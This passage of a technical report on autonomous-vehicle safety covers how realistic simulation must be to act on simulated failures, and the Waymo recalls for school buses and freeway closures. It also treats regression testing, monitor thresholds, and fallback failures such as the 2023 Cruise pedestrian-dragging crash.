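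Other failures never appear in simulation because nobody modelled the conditions that cause them. In the tests by Amini and colleagues, pedestrians stood still on the pavement, so no number of runs could have shown the car hitting someone who stepped into the road. Similarly, a planner that receives perfect object positions in simulation will never have to cope with an undetected cyclist.

Even if a simulator that learns from recorded drives reproduces them almost perfectly, it may be inaccurate once the car leaves the recorded path, as it does when it swerves to avoid a crash.

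A developer can look for these gaps by recreating real failures in simulation. In the track study, researchers took measurements from four track runs and simulated each run five times. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope accurately. If a failure from the road doesn't recur in simulation, the simulator needs correcting before anyone uses it to test the repair.

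### Filters and their costs

Teams can use several filters to remove false alarms before they act, but each can also remove real failures:

| Filter | What it is meant to remove | What it can remove by mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood threshold | Crashes that need very improbable behaviour or sensor errors | Failures whose probability the model underestimates |
| Replay in a second simulator | Crashes caused by errors in one simulator | Failures that only the first simulator models well |
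| Track test | Failures that don't happen to the real car | Failures that happen only in some runs or are hard to stage |
| Comparison with logged driving | Behaviour and sensor errors unlike any on record | Events too rare to appear in the logs |

Suppose a simulated car hits a pedestrian who turns sharply into the road, and none of 10,000 logged pedestrians made such a turn. With 95% confidence, the turn happens in fewer than about three crossings in 10,000. A fleet that meets 100,000 crossing pedestrians a day could therefore see it up to about 30 times a day, so the logs alone do not justify dismissing the crash.

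Track tests give stronger evidence but take much longer. In the 2020 study, eight people needed half a day to set up the scene and another half-day for about 25 runs. A team can do this for a few representative failures, but not for a thousand crash recordings a day.

Whether a filter is worthwhile depends on how many of the failures are real. Suppose a filter removes 90% of false alarms and 20% of real failures, and every change to the software has a 5% chance of causing a regression:

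- If 60 of 100 simulated failures are real, the filter prevents 48 changes and so about 2.4 regressions. It also leaves 12 real failures in the vehicle. The filter makes sense only if a regression is at least five times as harmful as one of those failures.
- If only six of the 100 are real, the filter prevents about 86 changes and 4.3 regressions, and leaves about one real failure. It now makes sense unless a real failure is more than about 3.6 times as harmful as a regression.

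A strict filter therefore suits a crude simulator better than a good one. The example leaves out engineering time, and including it would favour filtering in both cases.

### How much realism each response needs

The probability that would justify acting also depends on the response. Let p be the probability that a simulated failure is real, H the harm if the developer ignores a real failure, and C the cost of a needless change. If the change would fix the failure, acting is better when pH > (1 − p)C, which means

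p > C/(C + H).

If H is 100 and the harm from closing a junction for a week is 1, the developer should close it even if the failure has only a 1% chance of being real. If the harm from needless retraining is 25, because it may damage other skills, the developer should retrain only if that chance is above 20%. The developer therefore needs the least evidence for quick, reversible limits such as closing a junction.

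But setting a permanent ODD boundary requires far more evidence, because the simulator must correctly show how the failure rate changes with rain, light and speed. Lambertenghi and colleagues also distinguish, more generally, between the kind of evidence needed to find failures and the kind needed to estimate risk in service.

Monitors also differ in how much they depend on a realistic simulation. The monitor in the following-distance example needed a longer response time, and an engineer can measure response time on a track without trusting the simulated crash. But the alarm that Sinha and colleagues calibrated keeps its guaranteed miss rate only if the simulated runs resemble those in service. The alarm probably needs a more realistic simulation than retraining does, since training on somewhat unrealistic crashes can still improve a policy.

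Corrections to readable code may need the least realistic simulation. An engineer can confirm that the crosswalk policy ignored anyone on the kerb by reading it, even if the simulated pedestrian walked oddly. An engineer can't check a neural network this way. If simulated pedestrians have unnaturally sharp outlines, a network trained on them might learn to brake for the outlines, and the developer would find out only by testing it with real images.

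Assessment bodies already accept simulations with limited realism for some purposes. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, the virtual tests of Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, allow idealised perception but also require physical tests. A simulation with idealised perception can support conclusions about braking and steering, but not about whether a camera would have detected a pedestrian.

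### A study that could settle the question

Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks that pair simulated runs with physical ones and report all four combinations of pass and fail. To compare the responses, researchers would also have to develop fixes for the simulated failures and test them on a real car.

Researchers could draw 100 failures and 100 passes at random from simulation and run each three times on a track. These 600 runs would take 24 days at the pace of the 2020 study and would estimate, to within about 10 percentage points, the share of failures that recur on the track. The researchers would then retrain the policy twice, once using failures from a fast simulator and once using failures from a detailed one. Separately, they would set a monitor's thresholds twice, using the same two sets of failures. Testing these four versions on the same scenes would take another 96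 days. ODD limits would need no extra runs, because the researchers could calculate which of the original track failures each limit would have prevented and how many safe runs it would have excluded.

If the monitor worked equally well with failures from either simulator, but the retrained policy did much better with failures from the detailed one, monitors would need less realistic simulation than retraining does. If both remedies worked equally well with either simulator's failures, developers could search for failures in the fast simulator and use the time they saved for track tests.

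## Do fixes hold after release?

After a developer judges a simulated failure to be real and changes the vehicle to fix it, they still have to check whether the fix worked. The failure can come back because the fix missed its cause, a later update undid the fix, or a different fault leads to the same behaviour. Tests before release catch some of these problems, but others appear only when the new software runs in road conditions that nobody thought to simulate.

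The most detailed public records come from Waymo's recalls for passing stopped school buses and for driving into closed freeway lanes. They show how a fleet of several thousand vehicles can keep failing after a software fix. Waymo found both failures on public roads, so the records can't show how well fixes last for failures found in simulation.

### School buses

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the bus driver turns off the lights and folds in the arm. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its vehicles broke this rule because of a software feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A Waymo vehicle would stop for a school bus, or begin to, but the software would then determine that it might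 be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The Waymo vehicle then drove on to clear the way while the stop arm was still out.

The feature caused this behaviour only after Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Testing the feature and the new prediction method separately might not have revealed the fault, because the danger came from combining them.

| Date | Event |
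| --- | --- |
| 20 August 2025 | Software release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release widely |
| 22 September | First known event: a vehicle slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on before the arm folds in |
| October | Waymo investigates a rise in such events, finds the cause and writes a fix |
| 30 October | Its Field Safety Committee decides to release the fix outside the normal schedule |
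| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all 3,067 affected vehicles in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the remedy was adequate |

After the fix, getting out of another vehicle's way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its arm out. Waymo made other improvements around school buses, but doesn't report removing the feature or returning to the old prediction method. The priority change is narrow enough to state and test easily, but it helps only if the vehicle has recognised that the bus requires it to stop.

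Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, the last of them on 14 November, three days before the fix reached the whole fleet. Judged by those citations alone, the repair worked. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said in early December that it believed its recent fixes were sufficient and would not suspend service in school districts, despite a request from authorities in Texas.

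The Austin school district's own count looked worse. In a letter covered by The Robot Report, the district wrote that five of 19 incidents happened after Waymo said it had issued updates. By mid-January the count had reached 24, including one incident on 12 January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The 12 January incident happened eight weeks after Waymo had finished updating the fleet.

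### What the recall query shows

A recall query examines whether an earlier recall solved the problem. This one covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 2025, when Waymo had reported the fix complete. The agency will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

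Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that a query is not a finding that the fix failed. The word "most" is also hard to interpret without knowing what period NHTSA's count covers. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and schools were in session for roughly 35 weeks between then and the opening of the query. If there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks and 25 in the 35 weeks, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate fell by about two-thirds.

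If NHTSA's count stopped in mid-January, it covered only about six school weeks after the fix, so a majority in that period would mean that the weekly rate had risen by at least half. Bot Mutiny reports that NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so outsiders can't tell which reading is closer to the truth.

Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March, a statement St-Pierre (2026) also reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. The 12 citations in the filing came within about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. Schools were in session for roughly 20 weeks between the end of March and the start of the query. Going 20 weeks without a citation implies, with 95% confidence, an average of no more than 0.15 a week, about 90% below the earlier rate. This calculation assumes that police and bus cameras catch the same share of violations as before. They certainly miss some,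 since the first known event led to no citation.

Waymo's wording also suggests that citations continued until March, so later changes may account for much of the improvement. The known facts fit a November fix that removed one cause and left others at least as well as they fit one that failed. In the incident that led NHTSA to open its original investigation, a Waymo vehicle came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus and passed in front of it. School buses carry their stop arms on the left, where a car in that position may not detect them, and a rule about staying stopped has no effect if the car never recognises that it has to stop.

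### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. In Phoenix the following April, Waymo vehicles drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them.

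On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo concluded that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Better information about planned closures could do little to stop a vehicle already beside the cones from driving between them.

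Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on a recall of 3,871 vehicles on 8 June. Its original filing with NHTSA on 17 June promised software to keep vehicles out of construction zones and to detect when they were inside one. The amended filing describes a remedy with several layers:

| Layer | What Waymo changed | When it may not help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations | Better identification of planned construction zones | The closure is unplanned or differs from the plan |
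| Recognition | Better detection of construction zones | The cones or signs are unlike those the software can recognise |
| Priorities | Construction zones weigh more against other hazards | The software has not recognised the zone |
| Speed | The vehicle slows when it detects that it may be in a zone | The software does not suspect that it is in one |
| Emergency vehicles | Better response to them in a suspected zone | The software does not suspect that it is in one |
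| Remote assistance | Staff can do more to help a vehicle that has entered a zone | The vehicle reaches workers before staff can help |

Several of these layers can fail together because they depend on recognising the zone. Suppose that out of every 100 closures, the software misses one and recognises another but gives it too little weight. Correcting the weighting perfectly would only halve the number of closed zones the vehicle enters, and it still wouldn't slow down in the ones it missed. The operations layer is more independent, because Waymo can close a road on the map whether or not the vehicle recognises the cones.

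Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and all its driverless vehicles had the new software by 29 June, but the failures continued. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

The three vehicles on 9 November appear to be those that entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, although the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates that entry to 5 November. According to Rivers, another Waymo vehicle tried to overtake police the next day as they slowed traffic with a rolling roadblock, and it briefly drove onto the shoulder.

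California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. A spokesperson called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", and said the new incidents happened after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the incidents of 18 May. The order stands until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers driverless testing as well as the commercial service.

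Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets too, to "evaluate our performance", it told Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had been using them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall, 26E086. Rivers reports that it covers 4,488 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Waymo said that in unusual circumstances a vehicle may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. The company reported no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). As with the flooded-road recall, Waymo restricted where its vehicles drive while it worked on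 a remedy. It doesn't appear to have announced a remedy by early December.

The filings don't show whether the June remedy worked. They list 13 entries on three days in the spring and 11 in about six weeks in the autumn, but they don't give the number of freeway miles the vehicles drove or closures they met. If Waymo's freeway traffic had grown several times over, the rate of entries could have fallen. The autumn entries may also have had new causes, in which case the June remedy may have fixed the problem it was meant to fix.

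For a road worker, though, it makes no difference whether a car entered the closed lane because of an old fault or a new one. The DMV judged the remedy by its outcome, and by that measure it was not good enough. Waymo had responded to missed ramp signs in April and to cones in May, but its vehicles were still entering closed lanes in the autumn. Koopman and Wagner warned in 2016 about this cycle, in which a developer patches each failure as it appears.

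### Signals from police officers

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, over how its vehicles behave at intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal, the recall followed a collision involving a Waymo vehicle that had been obeying an officer's directions until something briefly blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo finished updating its vehicles on 6 November, nearly two weeks before the filing, but it is too early to know whether the update works.

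In this fault, as in the one with school buses, the vehicle recognised an instruction to stop and then moved before anyone had cancelled it. The causes may be quite different, since one involved a wrong priority and the other a blocked view. An engineer who agreed with Koopman and Wagner would still ask whether the same requirement was missing in both cases, that an instruction to stop remains in force until someone cancels it. If Waymo had tested that requirement broadly after the school bus recall, it might have found the second fault before the collision.

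### Testing each version against the last

Regression testing is the usual defence against updates that break something. The developer keeps a collection of test scenes, including scenes from every failure it has fixed, and runs them all on each new version. If an update brings back the fault with school buses, the school bus scenes should reveal it before release.

Regression test scenes are less useful if the developer also trained on them, because the retrained network may have overfitted to them. The tests also mainly protect against failures already seen. In August 2025, for example, Waymo would have needed to test a scene in which the old software stayed stopped for a bus and the new software did not, before it had any reason to expect a difference.

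Differential stress testing, the variant of AST that Lee and colleagues built to find regressions, searches for such scenes. It gives the old and new versions the same disturbances. Let d_new and d_old be how far each version was from failing, with zero for a failure. A simple reward for the search could have three parts:

- At every step, it receives log p(x | s), as in ordinary AST.
- If a run ends with a failure in the new version only, it receives a large bonus.
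- If a run ends in any other way, it receives d_old − d_new, which is larger when the new version came closer to failing than the old one did.

In the school bus case, the search could vary how the bus creeps forward, which vehicles queue behind it and how accurately the car tracks them. If the new version started moving while the stop arm was out and the old version remained stopped, an engineer would have a regression to investigate. But the simulator would need to include school buses, and the search would have to count moving while the arm is out as a failure, because the fault caused no collisions on the road.

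The comparison can miss failures that both versions share, because the search gives no bonus when both fail. If both drive into the same closed freeway lane, for example, the scene doesn't count as a regression. A developer checking a repair therefore also needs to run an ordinary search on the new version alone.

Timing can also explain a difference between two versions. Suppose the new version reaches a crossing half a second later than the old one. A search can find a pedestrian who steps out at a moment that makes the new version fail, but one who steps out at a different moment could make the old version fail. To check for this, the developer can swap the versions and search again. If both searches find failures that are about equally likely, neither version is clearly worse.

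To decide which version is safer overall, the developer can run both on the same random scenes and count the scenes in which only one fails. Suppose that in 100,000 scenes, the old version alone fails in 90 and the new version alone fails in 40. If the two were equally safe, either version would be equally likely to be the one that failed in each of these 130 scenes, and a split this uneven would happen less than once in 10,000 comparisons. The new version is better on these scenes, but it has 40 regressions that engineers should examine before release. Since simulators can give different results in identical runs, some of the 40 may disappear when the engineers repeat them.

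### How many miles without a failure

Once the new version is on the road, the simplest evidence that a fix works is that the failure stops happening. How long the developer has to wait depends on how rare the failure was. Suppose a fault causes one failure every 5 million miles on average, and failures occur independently at a constant rate. The chance of driving m million miles without one is e^(−m/5). For 95% confidence that the rate is now lower, this chance must be no more than 5%:

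m = 5 × ln 20 ≈ 15 million miles.

The developer needs about 24 million miles to reach the same confidence if one failure happens during the test, and about 31 million if two happen.

A good fix can fail this test by bad luck. The chance of completing 15 million miles without a failure depends on how much the fix really achieved:

| Share of failures the fix removes | Chance of 15 million miles without a failure |
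| --- | --- |
| None | 5% |
| Half | 22% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 99% | 97% |

A fix that removes 90% of failures would still miss the target about a quarter of the time. Neither a single failure after an update nor a few weeks without one therefore proves whether the fix worked.

A fleet of 3,871 vehicles that each drive 150 miles a day would cover 15 million miles in 26 days. But only miles where the failure could happen count as evidence that a fix works. If a tenth of the driving is on freeways, the fleet would need more than eight months to drive 15 million freeway miles. Similarly, a summer without school bus violations is almost no evidence that a school bus fix works, because few school buses run then.

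Few versions of the software stay in use for eight months. Waymo began replacing the release that caused the school bus fault about seven weeks after deploying it widely. A developer can combine miles from several versions only if it can argue that the updates in between didn't affect the behaviour in question. This is hard to argue for school buses, because a change to the prediction method altered what an older feature did.

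The assumption that failures are independent can also be badly wrong. Seven Waymo vehicles entered freeway construction lanes on 18 May, and three entered the same closure near Burlingame in November. Suppose a closure that confuses the software turns up once every 5 million miles and five vehicles enter it each time, for an average of one entry per million miles. If the entries were independent, the fleet would have only a 5% chance of going 3 million miles without one, so a developer who assumed independence might take such a run as proof that a fix worked. But the chance is 55% even with no fix, because the fleet would often not meet another confusing closure in that distance. The developer should count closures rather than vehicles.

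Releasing an update in stages allows a fairer comparison because vehicles with the old and new versions drive in the same weeks, weather and traffic. Waymo took 12 days to roll out its school bus fix, but failures were too rare for a comparison over that time to show much. The fleet had been receiving about one citation every four days, so if half the vehicles had the old software on an average day, they would have received only one or two citations during the rollout. A slower rollout would have given a clearer result but kept vehicles with the known fault on the road for longer.

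### What targeted simulation adds

Most of the 15 million miles provide no evidence about the fix, because the vehicle isn't near a school bus or a closed lane. Targeted simulation leaves those miles out. If a vehicle meets a closed lane once every 10,000 miles, one failure per 5 million miles is one failure per 500 closures. To show with 95% confidence that the new software fails less often, the developer needs about 1,500 simulated closures without a failure. A fleet would have to drive about 15 million miles to meet that many, but a simulator can run them in a day or two, before any vehicle has the update.

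The developer can also make the test harder than real driving. It can move the cones, hide a sign behind a lorry or put a stopped car where the vehicle must either hit it or enter the closed lane. Importance sampling can then correct for difficult closures being more common in the test than on real roads.

The calculation assumes that the simulated closures are like the real ones. Suppose that 1% of real closures are of a kind missing from the simulator, such as a rolling roadblock by police, and the vehicle always fails at them. The vehicle could pass all 1,500 simulated tests and still fail once per million miles, five times the rate the developer thought it had ruled out. More runs of the same scenes would increase the developer's confidence without revealing these failures.

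Road data can show how large this gap might be. To be 95% confident that fewer than one closure in 500 is of a kind missing from the simulator, the developer needs to sample about 1,500 real closures at random and find that the simulator can represent all of them. At one closure every 10,000 miles, that again takes 15 million miles of driving. However, human drivers can do this driving, the recordings can be older than the fix, and the same recordings can help to check later versions. With simulation, the developer still needs road data but doesn't have to start again with every update.

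The result also depends on how often vehicles meet closures. If they meet one every 2,000 miles instead of every 10,000, the software has to fail less than once in 2,500 closures, and the developer needs about 7,500 simulated runs. A company that expands into a city with more roadworks may have to repeat the analysis even though the software hasn't changed.

After release, developers can find out sooner whether a fix is working by tracking warning signs that are more common than the failure. For closed lanes, one such sign might be a vehicle recognising the cones late but still staying out of the lane. If late recognitions are 50 times as common as entries, 300,000 miles would be enough to show that late recognitions have become rarer. But this helps only if the warning sign and the failure share a cause. In the fault Waymo described in its school bus recall, the vehicles had recognised the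 bus and were stopping or had already stopped before they drove on past the stop arm, so a count of late recognitions could have looked normal.

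## Can a safety mechanism create new danger?

Waymo's vehicles drove past stopped school buses because of a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses. Other protections can also do harm, either by acting when nothing is wrong or by responding badly to a real danger. Engineers who favour monitors and fallbacks can argue that preventing a serious crash justifies a needless stop, but that depends on how often the mechanism acts needlessly and how its actions affect people nearby.

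### Why most interventions can be needless

Dangerous situations are rare in ordinary driving, so even an accurate monitor can be wrong most times it intervenes. In a hypothetical example, 100 of a fleet's 1,000,000 driving situations are dangerous. A monitor catches 95 of them but also intervenes wrongly in 0.1% of the other 999,900, or about 1,000 times. Only 95 of its roughly 1,095 interventions (about 9%) are justified.

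In a test where half of the million situations were dangerous, 99.9% of the same monitor's interventions would be justified. Scenes from a failure search are much closer to this second case, so they can't show how often the monitor intervenes when there is no danger.

Most monitors act when some measure of risk passes a threshold. Suppose the risk scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for safe situations and one for dangerous ones. Moving the threshold then gives these results:

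| Safe situations in which the monitor intervenes | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | Needless interventions | Share of interventions justified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 85 | 15 | 100 | 46% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 5 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 10,000 | 1% |

The last column doesn't show which setting is safest. Suppose every missed danger ends in a crash, every intervention is hard braking, and one needless braking in 1,000 causes a rear-end crash. The three settings then lead to about 15, 6 and 11 crashes. The middle one is safest, although more than nine in ten of its interventions are needless. The most sensitive setting catches four more dangers than the middle one but brakes needlessly 9,000 more times, so it is safer only if fewer than about one in 2,250 needless brakings causes a crash.

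The best setting can also depend on how severe the crashes are. If a rear-end crash does only a tenth as much harm as a missed danger, the most sensitive of the three settings becomes the best. Some drawbacks don't appear as crashes, such as the passive driving that SafetyNet's fallback layer added. The acceptable rate of false interventions differs between mechanisms, because a false alarm that slows the car slightly does far less harm than one that stops it on a motorway.

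### Crashes caused by needless braking

A driver following closely may not have time to react when the car ahead brakes for no visible reason. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the front car also brakes at 7 m/s², they need a gap of 22.5 metres to avoid a collision. If the front car brakes at only 3 m/s², about 6 metres is enough.

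Robotaxis have contributed to crashes this way on real roads. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concludes that hard braking by vehicles from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, contributed to four collisions. All four involved vulnerable road users (people not enclosed in a car, such as cyclists and motorcyclists), and three caused injuries. In one, in Las Vegas in April 2024, a test vehicle with a safety driver braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it while a motorcyclist was accelerating, apparently to overtake. The motorcycle hit the back of the vehicle, according to Zoox.

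Zoox updated its software and filed a recall covering 258 vehicles in March 2025. NHTSA (2025) gives two examples of what could trigger the hard braking: a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk and a motorcyclist approaching fast from behind. Braking hard in front of the motorcyclist makes a collision more likely.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had a similar problem. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) lists three possible causes of unexpected braking when someone suddenly came up behind. The software could predict that person's path wrongly, the sensors could be less precise at such close range, or the vehicle could react to a supposed risk ahead. Cruise told NHTSA that its vehicles braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do. Even if true, that doesn't show the remaining cases were acceptable, and NHTSA still asked for the recall.

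NHTSA's closing summary, *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), counts 7,632 hard brakings by Cruise vehicles and ten crashes to which the vehicles contributed, or about one crash for every 760 hard brakings. At that rate, the middle setting in the table would still be the best if all crashes were equally serious. But NHTSA counted appropriate hard brakings as well as needless ones. If only a tenth were needless and those led to all ten crashes, the rate would be one crash for every 76 needless hard brakings, and the least sensitive setting would be slightly better. A developer therefore needs to know how many of its vehicles' hard brakings were needless to set a sensible threshold.

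In their documents, both companies attribute the braking to the ADS as a whole. Some or all of it may therefore have come from the normal driving policy instead of a separate monitor, but the effect on the motorcyclist behind is the same either way.

### The Cruise pull-over

The best-documented case of a fallback causing serious harm also happened on the road. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

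Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software chose whether the car would pull out of traffic or stay where it was, based on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over protects people when a car with minor damage would otherwise stand in fast traffic, but it is the wrong response when someone is under the car.

The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the crash for the company and found no hardware or software faults that could have contributed to it. Its report, which Cruise (2024) published, attributes the second movement to two misjudgments of the situation. The first concerned the location of the impact, which the software inferred from the positions of tracked objects just before the collision. The pedestrian was so low and close that only her raised leg was in the laser scanners' view, and the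 software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. This triggered a stop in the outermost lane, a less severe response than the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered.

The car was already in the outermost lane, so this response should not have moved it. But the map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software ruled out stopping there. If either the software's assessment of the impact or the map had been correct, the car should have stayed still. The collision software already treated every object other than a vehicle as a person, but it misjudged where the pedestrian was, so better recognition of pedestrians would not have been enough.

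A different safety mechanism ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, one wheel turned out of step with the others, and the software treated the mismatch as a malfunction that required a stop. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. One of the car's cameras captured her legs throughout, but the software never identified them.

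Cruise recalled 950 driving systems and changed the software that detects collisions. According to the recall filing, a car with the update would have stayed stopped in the same incident. The filing doesn't describe the software's new rule, so outsiders can't judge how the car would behave after a slightly different collision.

Cruise had spent about three weeks looking for similar cases in its driving data and in simulation. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 vehicles drove 100 miles a day, that would mean one every three and a half months to three years. Cruise restarted supervised driving in May 2024, but it had ceased operations by the time NHTSA closed the investigation (*Automated Driving System*, 2025), so the new response was apparently never tested in driverless service.

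Koopman argues that the car should have waited for remote staff before moving. The staff connected within about five seconds, when the car was already pulling over. Suppose that a car standing in its lane for 30 seconds has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in another, equally harmful crash. Waiting is then safer if moving has a higher chance than that of injuring someone, and after a collision with a person the chance is far higher.

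### When a whole fleet waits for confirmation

Waiting for a person's approval can also go wrong. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. The cut affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

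Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that its choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

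Such a system can fail quickly, as an invented example shows. Ten staff who each need 30 seconds per request can together answer 20 a minute. In a blackout, 300 cars are driving in the affected area, and each sends a request after every ten minutes of driving. At first, 30 requests arrive each minute, so the queue grows. It stops growing only when about 100 cars are standing still, because the 200 still moving send 20 requests a minute. Each request then takes about five minutes. A test of one car at one dark junction would have missed this delay, because the car would have crossed safely after a 30-second pause.

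A commentary from Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, points out that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. Staff may then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

Waymo paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began giving the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also said it would improve its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders.

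In the example, halving the requests per car would cut the number of stopped cars from about 100 to about eight. But some confirmations presumably prevent mistakes, and Waymo doesn't say how often staff rejected what a car was about to do. Without that figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether the new behaviour is safer overall or only faster.

It is also unclear how well the changes would carry over to other emergencies. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis would handle an earthquake properly. An earthquake could cut the power, block roads and disrupt the mobile network at the same time, and remote staff might be unable to reach the cars at all.

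The following summer, dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in heavy traffic after San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Nobody reported an injury. The main trigger was congestion, so the incident doesn't show that the fix for dark traffic lights failed. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked California for statewide standards for autonomous vehicles during major events and emergencies, as ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports.

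A stopped car is probably less dangerous than one that brakes hard without reason. NHTSA reviewed cases in which Cruise vehicles became immobilised, and none led to a crash or an injury. The agency added that the risk depends heavily on where the car stops. Crash counts may also leave out harm to a patient whose ambulance is blocked by stopped robotaxis.

### Matching the response to the problem

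One way to reduce the harm from false alarms is to make the first response mild. Cruise used a scale of five levels for malfunctions, which Exponent's report reproduces:

| Level | Condition | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Harmless malfunction | Finish the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable malfunction in a safety system | Finish the trip, with stricter limits if needed, then return for repair |
| 3 | Malfunction that puts normal driving or the fallback at risk | Pull over at the side of the road |
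| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually and steer away from high-risk areas such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in lane |

A monitor can similarly make the car brake in stages. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second brakes at 3 m/s² when an alarm begins and at 7 m/s² if the alarm lasts more than 0.4 seconds. A false alarm that ends within that time slows the car by at most 1.2 metres per second. In a real emergency, the car needs about 3.3 metres more to stop than if it had braked hard immediately. That trade is worth making on an open road with a motorcycle close behind, but not when a child has just run out three metres beyond the car's shortest stopping distance.

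Grading works only if the software assesses the situation correctly. Cruise's collision response was already graded, but the software selected the wrong grade. A graded system therefore needs a rule for doubtful cases, and after a collision the safer rule is usually to remain stopped.

### Checking before the fallback moves the car

Koopman proposes that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath. A developer could implement this by recording each person near the car before the impact. If the sensors can no longer find one of them, the car stays still and contacts remote staff. This rule might have worked in the Cruise case even though the software got the impact location wrong, because it had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute before losing her.

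Zoox had the same problem as Cruise. In May 2025, an e-scooter rider ran into one of its stationary robotaxis in San Francisco and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider, according to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). Zoox paused its driverless operations. Within a week it had found the cause, updated the software, and run tests in simulation and on vehicles. The case shows that a car can make the same kind of mistake when it starts out stationary and has no pull-over to complete.

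The power cut is an argument against requiring human confirmation for everything, but not against requiring it for collisions with people. These collisions are rare and seldom happen to many cars in the same hour, so the requests would hardly lengthen a queue. A dark traffic light can affect hundreds of cars at once, so in that kind of event a car needs to be able to act safely without waiting for an answer.

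### Testing the mechanism itself

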